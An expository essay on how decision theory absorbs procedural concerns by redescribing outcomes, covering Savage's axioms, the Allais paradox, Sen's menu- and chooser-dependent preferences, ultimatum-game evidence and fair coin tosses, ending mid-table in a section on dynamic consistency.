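# Putting process into outcomes: how decision theory and AI reward functions absorb procedural concerns by redescription

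## Decisions, outcomes and the axioms that procedural concerns seem to break

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with what the agent believes and wants. The standard theory ranks options by the outcomes they may lead to, weighing each outcome by its probability. People also care about how an outcome comes about, such as who made the choice or which alternatives were available. Some of these procedural concerns look entirely reasonable but seem to violate the standard theory's axioms. A common reply is to include the process in the description of the outcome. Designers of AI systems face a similar question when they decide whether a reward function, the numerical score that a system learns to maximise, should depend only on the present state or also on how that state arose.

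The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an everyday example. At dinner, an acquaintance offers Erna a fruit basket that holds a single apple. Erna is polite and takes nothing, because she minds taking the last piece. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. The apple is the same in both cases, and she would enjoy eating it just as much.

### Acts, states and outcomes

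Much of the usual vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) starts with a person who does not know which of several states of the world is the true one. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence, or outcome, "is anything that may happen to the person", and Savage's examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

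| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

A lottery is simpler because it assigns probabilities directly to outcomes, without specifying states. Decision theorists write x ≽ y when an agent finds x at least as good as y, x ≻ y when she strictly prefers x, and x ~ y when she is indifferent. A choice function C describes her behaviour across menus, which are sets of available options. For each menu S, C(S) contains the options in S that she is willing to choose.

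A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). The formula for an act is the same, but uses the agent's own probabilities for the states instead of given ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Cardiff) = 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of only 1/2, so she should not give up Bangkok for it. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and changing them preserves the relative distances between the three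 utilities. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, Bangkok is at 4.

### Four axioms

**Transitivity** requires that if x is at least as good as y (x ≽ y), and y is at least as good as z (y ≽ z), then x is at least as good as z (x ≽ z).

Politeness can also lead a person to make choices that form a cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case from the economist Amartya Sen in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. The standard argument that such cycles are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents each time she trades for a stamp she prefers.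 If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument depends on the assumption that the preferred stamp is always worth some payment, whatever has happened before, and critics have questioned this.

**Property alpha** requires that if the agent would choose an option from a set, she would also choose it from any subset that contains it. In symbols, if T ⊆ S, x ∈ T and x ∈ C(S), then x ∈ C(T).

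Erna violates property alpha. She chooses the apple from {apple, nothing, orange}, but she chooses to take nothing when the options are {apple, nothing}. No ranking of the three options could produce both choices. The first requires the apple to be at least as good as taking nothing, and the second requires taking nothing to be strictly better. Her preference between the two depends on what else is on offer, which economists call menu dependence.

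**Independence** requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Formally, for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p greater than zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

Under the **sure-thing principle**, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the preference between those acts. Suppose that f and g have the same outcome in every state outside an event E, and that f′ and g′ also agree with each other outside E. If f′ is identical to f within E, and g′ is identical to g within E, then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′.

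Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Savage thought no other principle of decision beyond logic was so readily accepted, except possibly the assumption that preferences form an ordering.

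The best-known counterexample to both principles is the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

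Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, and gamble 3 to gamble 4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, so under the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4, so the two preferences contradict each other. In terms of expected utility, preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 means that u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500). Preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 gives the reverse inequality, so no assignment of utilities to the money prizes satisfies both.

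One explanation of the pattern is regret. Drawing ticket 1 and winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain 2,400 dollars than for someone whose alternative would probably have paid nothing too. On this explanation, for the Allais chooser, as for Erna, the value of a result depends on what else was available or might have happened.

Independence and the sure-thing principle are mathematically distinct, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, though they are closely related and philosophers often treat them as one. Independence applies to lotteries, which have no states, so using numbered tickets as states implicitly shifts the discussion from independence to the sure-thing principle. A defence of the sure-thing principle would not by itself justify independence.

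### What a representation theorem proves

The axioms matter because an agent whose preferences satisfy all of them can be described as maximising some numerical quantity. A theorem that shows this for a particular list of axioms is called a representation theorem. Under certainty, with finitely many options, it is enough for preferences to be transitive and complete (the agent can compare any two options). Some utility function will then give preferred options higher numbers.

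John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two conditions for lotteries, independence and continuity. Continuity requires that if y lies between x and z in the ranking, some lottery over x and z is exactly as good as y. They proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem takes probabilities as given. Savage's theorem derives both a utility function for outcomes and a single probability function for states from preferences among acts, provided that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

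The theorems describe the pattern of a person's preferences and don't imply that anyone performs the calculation. Savage allowed that his axioms could be read as a rough psychological theory, but he mainly used them "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to detect contradictions among one's beliefs. If the Allais preferences are what they appear to be, the chooser is not maximising the expected value of any utility function over the money prizes, and so is inconsistent by the theory's standard.

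### Which outcomes count as the same

Each axiom stated above refers to the same item twice. Transitivity assumes that the y the agent compares with x is the same y she compares with z. Property alpha applies only if the apple in the small menu is the same as the apple in the large one. The sure-thing principle applies only where two acts have "the same outcome" in a state, and independence only where both mixtures contain the same lottery N. We must therefore decide which outcomes are the same before we can say whether an agent has broken an axiom.

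Savage's omelet example shows how easy this step is to miss. A five-egg omelet appears in three cells of his table, described once on its own, once with a saucer to wash, and once with a good egg wasted. The outcomes already include part of how the omelet came about, and they have to, because the cook cares about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. If lemonade is better on hot days, then "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome for Savage's theory, which assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state where it occurs. The shopper needs two separate outcomes, "I drink lemonade in hot weather" and "I drink lemonade in cold weather".

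Savage knew that no model could cover every detail of a life and that people in practice reason about small worlds, which are simplified models fitted to the problem at hand. He conceded that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience. Mamou generalises this concession, arguing that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. The theory, in his view, has no test of whether this is true. A textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball, for example, assumes that the agent cares about the money and takes no pleasure in the colour.

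Even well-established findings of irrationality rest on an assumption of this kind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option became "400 people will die" and the gamble a one-third chance that nobody would, most preferred the gamble. These preferences are usually called inconsistent, and that is hard to dispute. But as Mamou observes, they are inconsistent only if 200 people saved and 400 people dead are the same outcome, and no axiom establishes that they are. He accepts that the theory can identify some faults in a description, such as a logical contradiction or a superfluous detail (for example, the temperature of the room when it is the same whatever the agent does). It cannot identify the omission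 of something the agent cares about.

### Redescription and consequentializing

Redescription, which some philosophers call reindividuation, uses this freedom to split one outcome into several finer ones so that an apparent violation of an axiom disappears. Erna's apple becomes two outcomes, "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange". The small menu is then no longer a subset of the large one, so property alpha does not apply to her pair of choices. In the Allais case, the zero on ticket 1 in gamble 1 becomes "nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars". Gambles 1 and 3 now differ on that ticket, so the sure-thing principle no longer links the two choices. In both cases the axiom is vacuously satisfied, because the situation it restricts no longer arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a serious argument for redescription to the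 philosopher John Broome: if the context of a choice changes how the agent sees an option, the description should reflect the change, and otherwise the context should not alter her preference. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) also argues that what a person prefers can depend on how the choice is made and on who makes it, and he calls an end result described together with its process a comprehensive outcome. Tversky raised the worry in 1975 that without constraints on redescription the axioms can always be satisfied and the theory becomes empty.

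Consequentializing similarly represents a moral theory's concerns about acts or procedures as a ranking of suitably described outcomes. In its simplest form, act-consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Many moral theories reject it because they hold that some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they lead to better results. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, proposes that whatever such a theory treats as relevant to the moral status of an act should count as relevant to the ranking of outcomes. "I lied" becomes a feature of every outcome of the lie, distinct from "someone else lied". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the method, the new ranking combined with act-consequentialism should yield the same verdicts as the original theory, or nearly the same, in every possible world. Portmore argues that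 any plausible theory can be treated in this way. Others disagree, including Campbell Brown, whom Schroeder (2017) cites in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, though Schroeder thinks it more important to ask whether one should consequentialize a theory than whether one can. Absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing the innocent whatever else is at stake, are difficult to consequentialize. This ban suggests a ranking in which any outcome with such a killing comes below every outcome without one. But almost everything a person does carries some small chance of killing an innocent person, so when outcomes are uncertain, the smallest difference in that chance would outweigh every other consideration.

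## Sen's comprehensive outcomes: preferences that depend on the menu and the chooser

Sen's 1997 paper describes a guest at a garden party who sees which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it, but if she chooses for herself, she takes a different chair because she does not want to rush for the best one. In another example, which resembles Erna's apple, someone who prefers mangoes to apples may refuse to take the last mango from a basket, yet be very pleased if somebody else forces it on her.

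Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the end result (here, who gets which chair or fruit), from the comprehensive outcome, which here also includes who did the choosing. If the guest cares only about culmination outcomes, her behaviour is puzzling, because she prefers the comfortable chair and is free to take it, yet she sits elsewhere. Her behaviour makes sense if she ranks comprehensive outcomes. She may like "the host put me in the best chair" more than "I picked a worse chair", and like that more than "I grabbed the best chair". When the host leaves the choice to her, only the last two are available and she takes the better one, so an economist who inferred that she likes hard chairs would be mistaken. Sen concludes that she may well be maximising.

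### A preference with two indices

Sen indexes the preference relation by the chooser and the menu. Here x ≽(j, S) y means that the guest finds x at least as good as y when person j chooses from the menu S. Her preference is chooser-dependent if changing only j can reverse her ranking of x and y, and menu-dependent if changing only S can reverse it.

Suppose basket S holds one mango, m₁, and two apples, a₁ and a₂. Basket T holds the same fruit and a second mango, m₂.

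| Who chooses | Basket | The guest's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The host, on her behalf | S (one mango) | m₁ ≻ a₁ |
| The guest | S (one mango) | a₁ ≻ m₁ |
| The guest | T (two mangoes) | m₁ ≻ a₁ |

The first two rows differ only in the chooser, and the last two only in the menu. The choices in the last two rows together violate property alpha. The guest is willing to take m₁ from T, so m₁ ∈ C(T). Since S ⊆ T and m₁ ∈ S, property alpha requires m₁ ∈ C(S). But from S she will take only an apple, so m₁ ∉ C(S).

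As with Erna, no single ranking could produce both choices. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this failure is more basic than a failure of transitivity, because there is no single relation between pairs of options that could be transitive or intransitive.

The indices remove the conflict, since ≽(guest, S) and ≽(guest, T) are different relations and each is orderly. This is too easy to be a satisfying answer. Sen himself warns that if we tag every option with its menu, the axioms no longer rule anything out. The indexed notation records that the menu matters but not why, and the reason limits how far a ranking can reasonably shift from one menu to the next.

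### Why the menu might matter

The guest may leave the comfortable chair to others because she hopes for another invitation. The process then has no importance of its own. She gives up some comfort today for a good reputation and its later benefits, and a description of the culmination outcome that covered the next few years would already account for her choice. Alternatively, she may follow a norm of not grabbing the best of anything. She would then leave the chair even if nobody could find out, which is one way to tell the two motives apart. Sen also allows that the process may affect how she feels at the time. She might not enjoy a chair that she had raced the other guests to reach.

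Baccelli and Mongin take two examples from an earlier paper by Sen, published in 1993, as their test cases. The first involves a norm of this kind. An agent chooses a piece of cake before someone else does. There are three pieces, x, y and z, from smallest to largest, and she takes y. If only x and y are on the plate, she takes x. Her rule is to take the second-largest piece, so which piece she can politely take depends on the menu.

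Freedom of choice is another reason preferences can depend on the menu. Sen has often noted that fasting differs from starving, although both involve going without food, because someone fasts only if she could have eaten. This difference can also lead people to violate property alpha. A protester might eat nothing when a full meal and a crust of bread are both available, but eat the crust when it is the only food available, because refusing a crust would make no point. She chooses "nothing" from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

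In Sen's second example from 1993, the menu matters because the agent learns something from it. An acquaintance invites her home for tea, and she prefers going to staying away. Then the acquaintance offers her a choice between tea and cocaine, and she prefers to stay away. The offer of cocaine changes what she believes about the household, and tea there no longer appeals to her.

Baccelli and Mongin credit Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu with distinguishing the cake case from the tea case. In the cake case, the menu changes the criterion the agent applies, whereas in the tea case it changes only her information. If she had known about the cocaine all along, she would have turned down the plain invitation to tea as well, and her choices would have satisfied property alpha. The cake-eater already knows everything relevant about the cake, so more information would not make her choices satisfy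 it. The tea case therefore seems to be a much weaker challenge to the axiom, because an agent can reasonably choose differently after learning something important, and here she learns it from the menu.

### Frisch's cakes and the last mango

Some apparent menu dependence comes from describing the options too narrowly. Sen takes an example from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch and his wife have two different cakes for dessert, and she hands him the tray. He knows which one he would enjoy more, but he thinks this is irrelevant. He wants to know which cake she prefers so he can take the other.

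Call the cakes A and B, and suppose that both of them like A better. Frisch takes B. If the tray had held a second A, he could have taken an A and still left one for her. As choices between cakes, these two violate property alpha in the same way as the mangoes do: he takes A from the larger tray and refuses it from the smaller one. Now list what both of them eat, with his cake first. The tray with one A gives him a choice between (A, B) and (B, A). On the tray with two, assuming that she takes the best cake left, he can have (A, A) or (B, A). A single ranking covers both trays:

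(A, A) ≻ (B, A) ≻ (A, B)

This modest redescription includes only who eats what, which Frisch obviously cares about. He can still contradict himself, because the same pairs can come up on other occasions. If a waiter offered the couple two ready-made trays, (A, B) and (B, A), and Frisch asked for the first, his choice would conflict with the ranking above, and he would have to explain what else had changed.

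The same treatment works for the polite cake-eater if she is thinking about the other person. Assume that the second person takes the largest piece left. From three pieces, she can get the pairs (x, z), (y, z) and (z, y), and from two pieces (x, y) and (y, x). Both her choices follow if she dislikes having the larger piece and otherwise wants as much cake as she can get.

Sen says that a redescription of this kind may not be available for rules such as "never take the last fruit". Suppose that nobody else at the party wants the last mango, and that the host will throw it away in the evening. Whether the basket holds one mango or two, if the guest takes one, she eats a mango and everyone else eats what they would have eaten anyway. If she still leaves the last one, a list of what people eat can't explain her choice. Her rule depends on what else is on the menu, so the description has to include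 the menu too.

Baccelli and Mongin quote a redescription that does this for the cake. The two menus become {next-to-largest piece, largest piece} and {smallest piece, next-to-largest piece, largest piece}, and the agent takes the next-to-largest piece from both. They write that after such a change the two menus can no longer be compared as sets, so property alpha holds vacuously. That seems wrong for this version. Taken at face value, the first menu is a subset of the second, and the agent chooses the same item from each, so she satisfies the axiom non-vacuously. The problem with this redescription is instead that the labels no longer show how much cake there is, so an agent who ranks only positions would have to take the next-to-largest piece even if it were a crumb.

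### Rebuilding choice theory around the examples

Economists have also developed general theories of choice for such cases, and Baccelli and Mongin examine whether two of them preserve property alpha.

The first, by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in 2009, deals with external norms. For each menu S, the norm forbids a set of options f(S), and the agent must choose from the rest, S − f(S). Apart from this constraint she behaves like an ordinary chooser, and Bossert and Suzumura show that most of the standard theory carries over with limited changes. The cake-eater wants the largest piece she can politely take. When the menu is {x, y, z}, the norm forbids z, and she takes y. When the menu is {x, y}, the norm forbids y, and she takes x. Her ranking of the pieces by size is the same in both cases. In his own paper, Sen treats rules like this as constraints that a person imposes on herself,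 and proves theorems about when a preference could replace them.

Baccelli and Mongin restate property alpha in the framework of Bossert and Suzumura, who do not discuss it. The restated property says that if every permissible option in S is also permissible in S′, the agent chooses y from S′, and y is permissible in S, then she must choose y from S. In the example, S is the plate with two pieces and S′ is the plate with three. The first condition holds because only x is permissible in S, and both x and y are permissible in S′. The second holds because she takes y from the three pieces. The third fails because politeness forbids taking y when it is the larger of two pieces. She therefore satisfies the axiom vacuously.

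The second theory, published by Bossert in 2001, is built for the tea. Its central idea is that an option under incomplete information is really a set of outcomes. There are four outcomes in this case:

- a: having tea in a house where nobody uses cocaine
- b: having tea in a house where people do
- c: staying away
- d: going and having cocaine

When the acquaintance mentions only tea, accepting could lead to either a or b, so the option is the set {a, b}. Staying away is {c}. Once the acquaintance offers cocaine, the agent knows what kind of house it is, so accepting tea is now {b}, and having cocaine is {d}. She ranks the single outcomes a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d. If she also prefers the uncertain invitation to staying at home, so that {a, b} ≻ {c}, one ordering explains why she picks {a, b} from the menu {{a, b}, {c}} and {c} from the menu {{b}, {c}, {d}}. Property alpha again does not restrict these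 choices, because the first menu contains {a, b}, which is missing from the second, and so the first is not a subset of the second.

Baccelli and Mongin credit both theories with turning an anecdote into choice theory, but they object that a successful defence of an axiom should do more than stop it from applying. If rationality requires property alpha and Sen's agents are rational, they argue, then the restated axiom should require the puzzling second choice, given the first. It does not do so in either theory. The agent takes the small piece of cake because the norm rules out her other options, and she turns down the tea because of what she has learned.

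This is a demanding standard, and the axiom constrains choice in these theories more than the two examples suggest. Add a fourth piece of cake, w, smaller than the others. From all four pieces the polite agent may take w, x or y, and she takes y. The restated axiom then requires her to take y from {x, y, z} as well, although x is also permissible there. Similarly, suppose that a neighbour tells the tea-drinker about the cocaine, and the acquaintance then offers only tea. Her menu is {{b}, {c}}, a subset of the menu from which she chose {c}, so property alpha requires her to stay away. The axiom therefore does constrain people with norms and people who learn from menus, but Baccelli and Mongin are right that it does not apply to the pairs of choices that Sen used against it.

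### The same offer with different alternatives

There is good experimental evidence that alternatives matter to real people as they do to Sen's imaginary guests. It comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used a version with only two possible offers. One was always 8/2, with eight units for the proposer and two for the responder. The other varied across four games. It was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0, or 8/2 again, which left the proposer no real choice.

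Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, reprint the results. Forty-five pairs of people played all four games. The responders stated in advance how they would answer each possible offer, so every game has 45 answers to the 8/2 offer, regardless of how many proposers made it.

| Proposer's other option | Proposers who offered 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Rejection rate |
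|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 14 | 20 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 33 | 12 | 27% |
| 8/2 | no real choice | 8 | 18% |
| 10/0 | 45 | 4 | 9% |

A responder who cared only about her own money would always accept, since two is more than nothing. A dislike of inequality would explain why some people reject 8/2, but not why the rejection rate changes with the alternative. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, a person who is behind values an outcome at her own payoff minus α times the gap, where α measures how much she minds being behind. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 − 6α and rejecting it is worth 0, so she should reject if α is greater than 1/3 and accept if it is smaller, whichever game she is playing. But 20 people rejected the offer when the alternative was 5/5 and only four when it was 10/0, so at least 16 of the 45 must have answered the same offer differently in the two games.

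The responder's own menu never changed. She always chose between accepting (8, 2) and rejecting it for (0, 0), so strictly speaking nobody violated property alpha. The menu that mattered was the proposer's, and Sen's notation allows for this, because the j and S in ≽(j, S) may refer to somebody else's choice. The modest redescription that worked for Frisch is not enough here, because the pair (8, 2) already lists what both people get, and responders still treated it as a different outcome when 5/5 had been available. Falk and colleagues conclude that the experiment casts doubt on economists' practice of defining an action's utility by its consequences alone, irrespective of the alternatives. They also conclude that models based only on the distribution of money cannot fully capture how people punish unkindness. The distribution still matters to some people, since eight rejected 8/2 even when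 the proposer could do nothing else.

The alternatives may matter because responders judge the proposer's intentions. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person was dividing ten francs with them, and to rate how kind various divisions were on a scale from −100 to +100. On average they rated 8/2 at −71 when the other person could also have chosen 5/5 or 2/8, and at −48 when the only other choice was 2/8. The rating was −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the rater. The rejection rates follow the same order. People apparently find it hard to blame someone who did the best she could, and they don't expect her to hand over the larger share.

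Falk and Fischbacher build this into a utility function. The kindness of an offer is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor. For 8/2 the difference is 2 − 8 = −6. In the simplest version of the model, the factor is 1 if the proposer could have given more and ε otherwise, where ε is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. A responder with ε = 0 minds only deliberate unfairness, while one with ε = 1 minds an unfair result equally whether or not it was deliberate. The responder gains utility from hurting an unkind proposer, in proportion to the unkindness, and weighs this gain against the two units she loses by rejecting the offer.

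The simple version cannot reproduce the whole pattern. It gives 8/2 the same kindness whether the alternative is 5/5 or 2/8, because either alternative would have been better for the responder. Falk and Fischbacher refine the model for this case so that an alternative counts for less if it would have left the proposer behind. The simple version also gives 8/2 the same kindness whether the alternative is 8/2 or 10/0, since the proposer could not have given more in either game. Rejections fell from eight in the first of these games to four in the second, but a difference of four people is weak evidence. It also isn't clear that offering 8/2 instead of 10/0 shows goodwill, because 40 of the 45 responders would have rejected 10/0, which gave even a selfish proposer good reason to avoid it.

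Cox and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on entitlement. In their model, the responder compares her offer with a reference payoff that she feels she is due, and an offer below it makes her less willing to let the other person profit. They estimate the reference payoff separately for each game, at about 2.5 units when the alternative is 5/5, 1.9 when it is 2/8, 1.6 when it is 8/2 and 1.3 when it is 10/0. The estimates for the 5/5 and 10/0 games differ by far more than chance would explain. The model matches the observed acceptance rates almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for it, because the model has eight adjustable parameters and the games produce only seven distinct acceptance rates. The estimates do show that one fixed idea of a fair share would not fit the data.

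The alternatives may also give the responder information, as they do in the tea example. David Levine's model, which Cox and colleagues summarise, assumes that people care more about the payoffs of those they believe to be generous. A proposer who passes over 5/5 reveals that she is probably not generous, and a responder may then prefer that she get nothing. On this reading, the responder's attitudes to generous and selfish people stay fixed, and the proposer's menu only helps the responder judge which kind of person the proposer is. We cannot tell from the rejection rates alone whether the menu changed the responder's criterion or the responder's beliefs about the proposer.

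In a 1995 study by Sally Blount, which Falk and Fischbacher use to test their theory, responders accepted low offers much more often when a random device had generated them, though some still rejected the very lowest. Because a random device has no intentions and no character to reveal, the result fits both the first explanation and Levine's and doesn't distinguish between them. It also supports Sen's idea that the identity of the chooser matters.

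Reputation is the hardest motive to exclude. Cox and colleagues report that James Cox and Cary Deck later ran the game with the 5/5 alternative under a double-blind protocol, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. They found no significant tendency to punish the proposer. Some people who rejected 8/2 in the original experiment may have cared partly about how accepting it would look.

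## Fair lotteries: adding the history of a draw to its result

Sen's examples of the guests and cake-eaters don't involve chance. Procedural concerns also arise when chance decides the result, and there they conflict with expected utility theory itself. People toss coins or draw straws when several of them have an equal claim to something only one can have. Many think this is fairer than just picking someone, even though only one person gets it either way.

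Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used such a case against the economist John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe it as a choice between giving a good to Robbie, giving it to Bobbie, and tossing a fair coin. Harsanyi's theory ranks the three options equally, but many people prefer the toss because it gives both men a chance. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a similar example in which a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

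### Why expected utility cannot favour the coin

Call the children Anna and Ben, and set the mother's utility at 0 if nobody gets the treat and at 10 if either child does. The coin toss then has an expected utility of

½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10,

which is exactly what she gets by giving the treat to Anna. Changing the odds makes no difference, since 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for every p. Nor does it help to suppose that she slightly favours one child. If Anna's having the treat were worth 11, the toss would be worth 10.5, which is better than giving it to Ben but worse than giving it to Anna. An average never exceeds the largest of the numbers that go into it, so no utilities for the two allocations can make the toss better than both.

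The axioms lead to the same result without any numbers.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Anna | Anna has it | Anna has it |
| Give it to Ben | Ben has it | Ben has it |
| Toss the coin | Anna has it | Ben has it |

The mother is indifferent between the entries in each column. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that her preference for the toss therefore violates State Dominance, the condition that two acts are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. This condition is weaker than the sure-thing principle and very widely accepted. Her preference also violates independence. She is indifferent between Anna's having the treat and Ben's having it, so independence requires her to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "Ben has it". The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second gives Ben the treat for certain.

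Redescription changes the last row of the table. Its entries become "Anna receives it after a fair draw" and "Ben receives it after a fair draw", and the mother may value these more highly than the same allocations without a draw. If she gives each of them 12, the sum is

½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12,

and she should toss the coin. Her indifference between the two plain allocations no longer has any bearing on the toss, because neither of them is among its possible results. The fairness of the draw has become a feature of each result, whichever way the coin lands. Broome, among others, thinks that fairness is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, though doing so creates a difficulty for Savage's theory, which also asks the agent to rank acts that yield "after a fair draw" in states where nobody drew anything.

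### Dr Chang and the price of fairness

Sen's 1997 paper includes a medical version, in which Dr Chang has enough medicine to treat only one of two sick children. Medical cases are rarely as evenly balanced as the mother's. Suppose that treating the first child is worth 91 to a doctor and treating the second is worth 90, because the medicine is slightly more likely to cure the first. A coin toss between them is worth 90.5 on average, so a doctor who counted only cures would treat the first child. If a fair draw adds 2 to either result, the toss is worth 92.5 and she should toss the coin.

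Adding 2 for a fair draw also constrains her other choices. If treating the second child were worth only 80, the toss would be worth 85.5 + 2 = 87.5, and she should treat the first child without a draw. If she tossed a coin here too, she would have to value fairness more highly than she first appeared to. As long as the bonus for a fair draw stays the same from case to case, someone's choices can still be inconsistent under the redescribed theory.

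A doctor might toss a coin for reasons other than fairness. She may also dread being the person who refuses treatment to a child, and the coin spares her from deciding. Her preference is then chooser dependent, like that of the guest at Sen's garden party, who liked the best chair only if the host put her in it. Either motive would usually lead her to do the same thing, but a heavily biased coin would satisfy only her wish to avoid choosing. It relieves her of the choice as well as a fair coin does, but gives one of the children almost no chance.

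### Biased coins

The description "after a draw" is too coarse for someone who cares about fairness. If the bonus of 2 applied after every draw, the mother would be just as happy with a coin that favoured Anna by 99 to 1 as with a fair one. If it applied only when the odds were exactly equal, a coin with a 51% chance of heads would be worth no more to her than picking a child herself. Someone who cares about fairness would presumably think the 51% coin nearly as good as a fair one and the 99% coin little better than favouritism.

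The utility of "Anna receives it" must therefore depend on the chance she had of receiving it. For example, if that chance was p, the draw could add 8p(1 − p) to the value of either result.

| Anna's chance | Ben's chance | Added by the draw | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 11.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 11.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 10.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

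Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar pattern by suggesting, more generally, that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. The table fits this idea if a chance p is worth 14p − 4p² to each child. A certainty is then worth 10 and a half-chance 6, so two half-chances are worth 12 in total, compared with 10 when one child has a certainty and the other has no chance. They consider this preference for equal chances rationally permissible but not required. They leave open whether to accommodate it by giving up State Dominance or by including the chances in the outcomes.

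Adding the history of a draw to its result means we can no longer measure utilities by adjusting the odds. That method worked for the traveller's utility for Bangkok only because Cardiff was the same prize at any odds. When we adjust the odds of the mother's draw, we replace its prizes with new ones. We could still ask her to compare draws and work out a formula like the one above, but the formula would come from our theory of fairness, and the axioms would not limit its shape.

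### After the coin has landed

Suppose the mother tosses the coin, it comes up for Anna, and Ben asks for another toss. If the mother considers only what can still happen, she faces the same choice as before the first toss. Giving Anna the treat is still worth 10 and a toss is still worth 12, so she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so she never gives either child the treat.

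An agent is dynamically consistent if she follows her original plan at each later choice. The mother who tosses again is not dynamically consistent, since she planned to let the first toss decide. The puzzle seems to arise for anyone who strictly prefers a lottery to each of its prizes. Most mothers would presumably refuse the second toss, and the question is whether they can justify refusing.

Bradley and Stefánsson justify it by working out the chances each plan gives the children from the beginning. In every row below, Ben gets the treat if he wins the first toss, and the rows differ only in what the mother does if Anna wins. The utilities come from the formula for biased coins.

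| If Anna wins the toss, the mother | Anna's overall chance | Ben's overall chance | Utility |
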